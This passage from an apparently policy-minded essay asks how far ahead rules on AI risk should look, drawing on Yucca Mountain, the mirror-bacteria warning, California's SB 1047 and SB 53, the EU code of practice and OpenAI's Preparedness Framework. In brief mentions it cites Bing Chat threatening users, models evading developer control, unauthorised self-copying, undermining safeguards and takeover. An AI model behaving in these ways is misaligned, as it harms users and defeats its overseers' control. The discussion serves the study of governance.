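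EPA explained that experts could put reasonable bounds on how rock and climate would change, but that there was "an essentially unlimited number of predictions" to make about future societies. Holding technology fixed can make the analysis more cautious, since future doctors may cure the cancers that radiation causes. It can also leave out dangers, such as future miners drilling through the repository because nobody remembers what is in it. The rule covers drilling separately by requiring the department to calculate its consequences.

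Yucca Mountain is a poor precedent for keeping AI safety arguments close to existing technology. Under its rule, analysts hold technology fixed while they study a hazard that comes from rock and water. When technological change is the hazard, holding it fixed removes what they are trying to study. The case is a more useful precedent for separating what experts can bound from what they can't. For example, a physicist may be able to bound the strength of a machine that nobody has built, even when no one can say which government will own it.

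The agency was probably wise not to rely on predictions about society. The Department of Energy moved to withdraw its licence application in 2010, about 16 months after the million-year rule took effect, because a new administration had decided against the site.

### A warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have gone further and asked people not to build mirror bacteria, at least ten years before anyone could. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

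In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might kill people, animals and plants on a very large scale. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

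They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and that governments stop people from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on research into single mirror molecules, which may make good medicines, or on most work to build ordinary cells from scratch.

Much of this argument rested on evidence from existing biology, even though the technology itself doesn't exist. A natural bacterium shows that the design works, since its mirror image would function the same way if it had suitable nutrients. Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria can live on them. Tests had also shown that mirror proteins don't reliably make the body produce antibodies. Scientists could therefore check several steps of the argument without making the organism, which they can't do for a self-copying diamond machine.

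The warning seems to have worked so far. Two people who helped write it said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research to create mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also found no group known to be working on mirror life. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board had concluded in March that the ability to make it was growing. In November, Glickstein (2026) still estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away.

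Waiting would be especially dangerous with mirror life. In RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect few reliable warning signs and think that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want governments to start on treaties and laws straight away, because those take longest. Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could be spread across the world's ecosystems fast enough. In Mosca's terms, no realistic *y* would be short enough once the organism had escaped, so the only option is to prevent its creation.

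AI could also bring mirror life sooner than estimated. *Biological risk from the mirror world* says it is decades away on the present course, but notes that this estimate doesn't account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up biology.

Scientists gave up little by not making mirror bacteria, because few laboratories wanted to make them, the benefits were small, and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Advanced AI, by contrast, is already valuable to more than a billion users, several companies are racing to improve it, and nobody knows which model would be the first that could take over. The mirror life warning is therefore good evidence that scientists will sometimes act on a danger ten or more years ahead, but weaker evidence that governments and companies would do so when they had to give up a lot.

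### California's veto and the argument about evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

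Much of the opposition concerned how far ahead to look. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which members of Congress told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause such harm. In his veto message, Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

But Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wanted rules informed by an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. His stated position was closer to arguing from measured trends than to considering only existing capabilities. He also objected that the bill applied to models based on their cost and size, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous.

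Casper and colleagues think that demanding evidence can be self-defeating. If a government refuses to require disclosure until it has evidence of danger, companies can keep the evidence private and the government will never have enough. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

They add that the available evidence is a biased sample, because researchers study what is easy to measure, many of them have worked for or taken money from technology companies, and there is no data on unprecedented failures until they happen. For example, the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

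Engineers had found damaged seals on shuttle boosters before the Challenger disaster, and some argued against flying the night before the launch. Managers gave more weight to the record of successful flights than to this evidence of danger in the hardware. The disaster supports looking inside AI systems and companies, but it doesn't show that people should act when nobody has found anything wrong.

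Casper and colleagues also invite readers to match three quotations about needing more evidence to the debates over tobacco, climate change and AI. The quotations sound alike, but by 1965, when a doctor used one of them to defend tobacco, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer. People can ask for more evidence whether the evidence they have is good or bad, and one has to look at the studies to tell which it is.

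Their criticism of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors, is partly about conflicts of interest, because the article didn't disclose that five of its authors had ties to companies. The article's position was fairly mild. It said risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for cheap or reversible ones.

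Casper and colleagues want much the same policies first. They distinguish rules about what a company may build from rules about process, such as duties to test models, keep records and report incidents. They list 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence. A government can adopt most of these goals without deciding whether a takeover is likely. Narayanan, one of the 17 authors, had already called for incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

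After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report moved the two sides closer together. Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the group, was also one of the 17 authors. The group counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other technologies as evidence, along with harm already observed. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. But weapons designers could predict this because they had a well-tested theory of explosions, and nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI's goals will develop.

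Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, a year after the veto. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, without specifying what technology the model would use.

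### Rules that wait for a warning sign

SB 53 requires companies to plan for foreseeable risks but doesn't specify how many years ahead. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about looking ahead. Signing it is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess four kinds of serious risk, one of which is people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. They divide each risk into levels according to what a model can do, and must define at least one level that their model hasn't reached. They must also estimate, with reasons, when they will build a model that passes the highest level reached so far. The estimate may be a range or a set of probabilities. So these companies already have to forecast under European rules, but only as far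 as the next level.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, works similarly. The April 2025 version set "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI, and these levels were still in use in December 2026. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level was progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

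Under that version, OpenAI fully tracked a risk only if it was plausible, severe and measurable, among other things. It put other abilities in a separate group for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself without permission, undermine safeguards and work alone for long periods. These are the abilities a takeover would need most. The separation was sensible because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure, but it leaves the weakest commitments for the abilities that are hardest to measure.

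| Rule | When it applies | How far ahead people must look |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | When a company trains a very expensive model | To the harm that this model could do |
| SB 53 | When a large developer trains or uses a model above a set amount of computation | To foreseeable catastrophic risks from its models |
| EU code of practice | When a company that has signed it develops one of the most capable models | To the next level of risk, with an estimated date |
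| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | When a model may have reached a defined level of ability | To levels the company can describe and measure |

None of these rules assumes technology 100 years away or requires proof that a takeover has nearly happened. They regulate AI according to its abilities or the harm it causes, so they would cover an AI that designed molecular machines as well as one that stole passwords, if somebody noticed the ability in time.

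The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may be stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. The report recommends no particular policy, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, so it can't settle how much evidence is enough to act on.

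A statement carried by the news agency AAP mentions one practical method, "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a dangerous ability. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that tests before release don't always predict how a model will behave in use, and that the report favours several layers of protection.

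An if-then commitment suits people who disagree about when danger will arrive, because those who expect no danger also expect never to have to act on the promise. It works only if the precaution can be put in place after the warning sign and before the danger. The eight months between AISI's two hacking results would be long enough to restrict access to a model or improve a company's monitoring, but far too short to replace a hospital system's software, negotiate a treaty or train a generation of inspectors.

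Safeguards that take a long time to build have to be started on the basis of a forecast. A government could decide, for example, to start a 15-year programme once the estimated chance that it will be needed within 16 years passes some agreed level. The estimates that European companies now have to make could help with the last few years of such a forecast. For the rest, the government would have to rely on longer trends and on what physics allows. The persuasion tournament's forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so the government would be prudent to set the level low.
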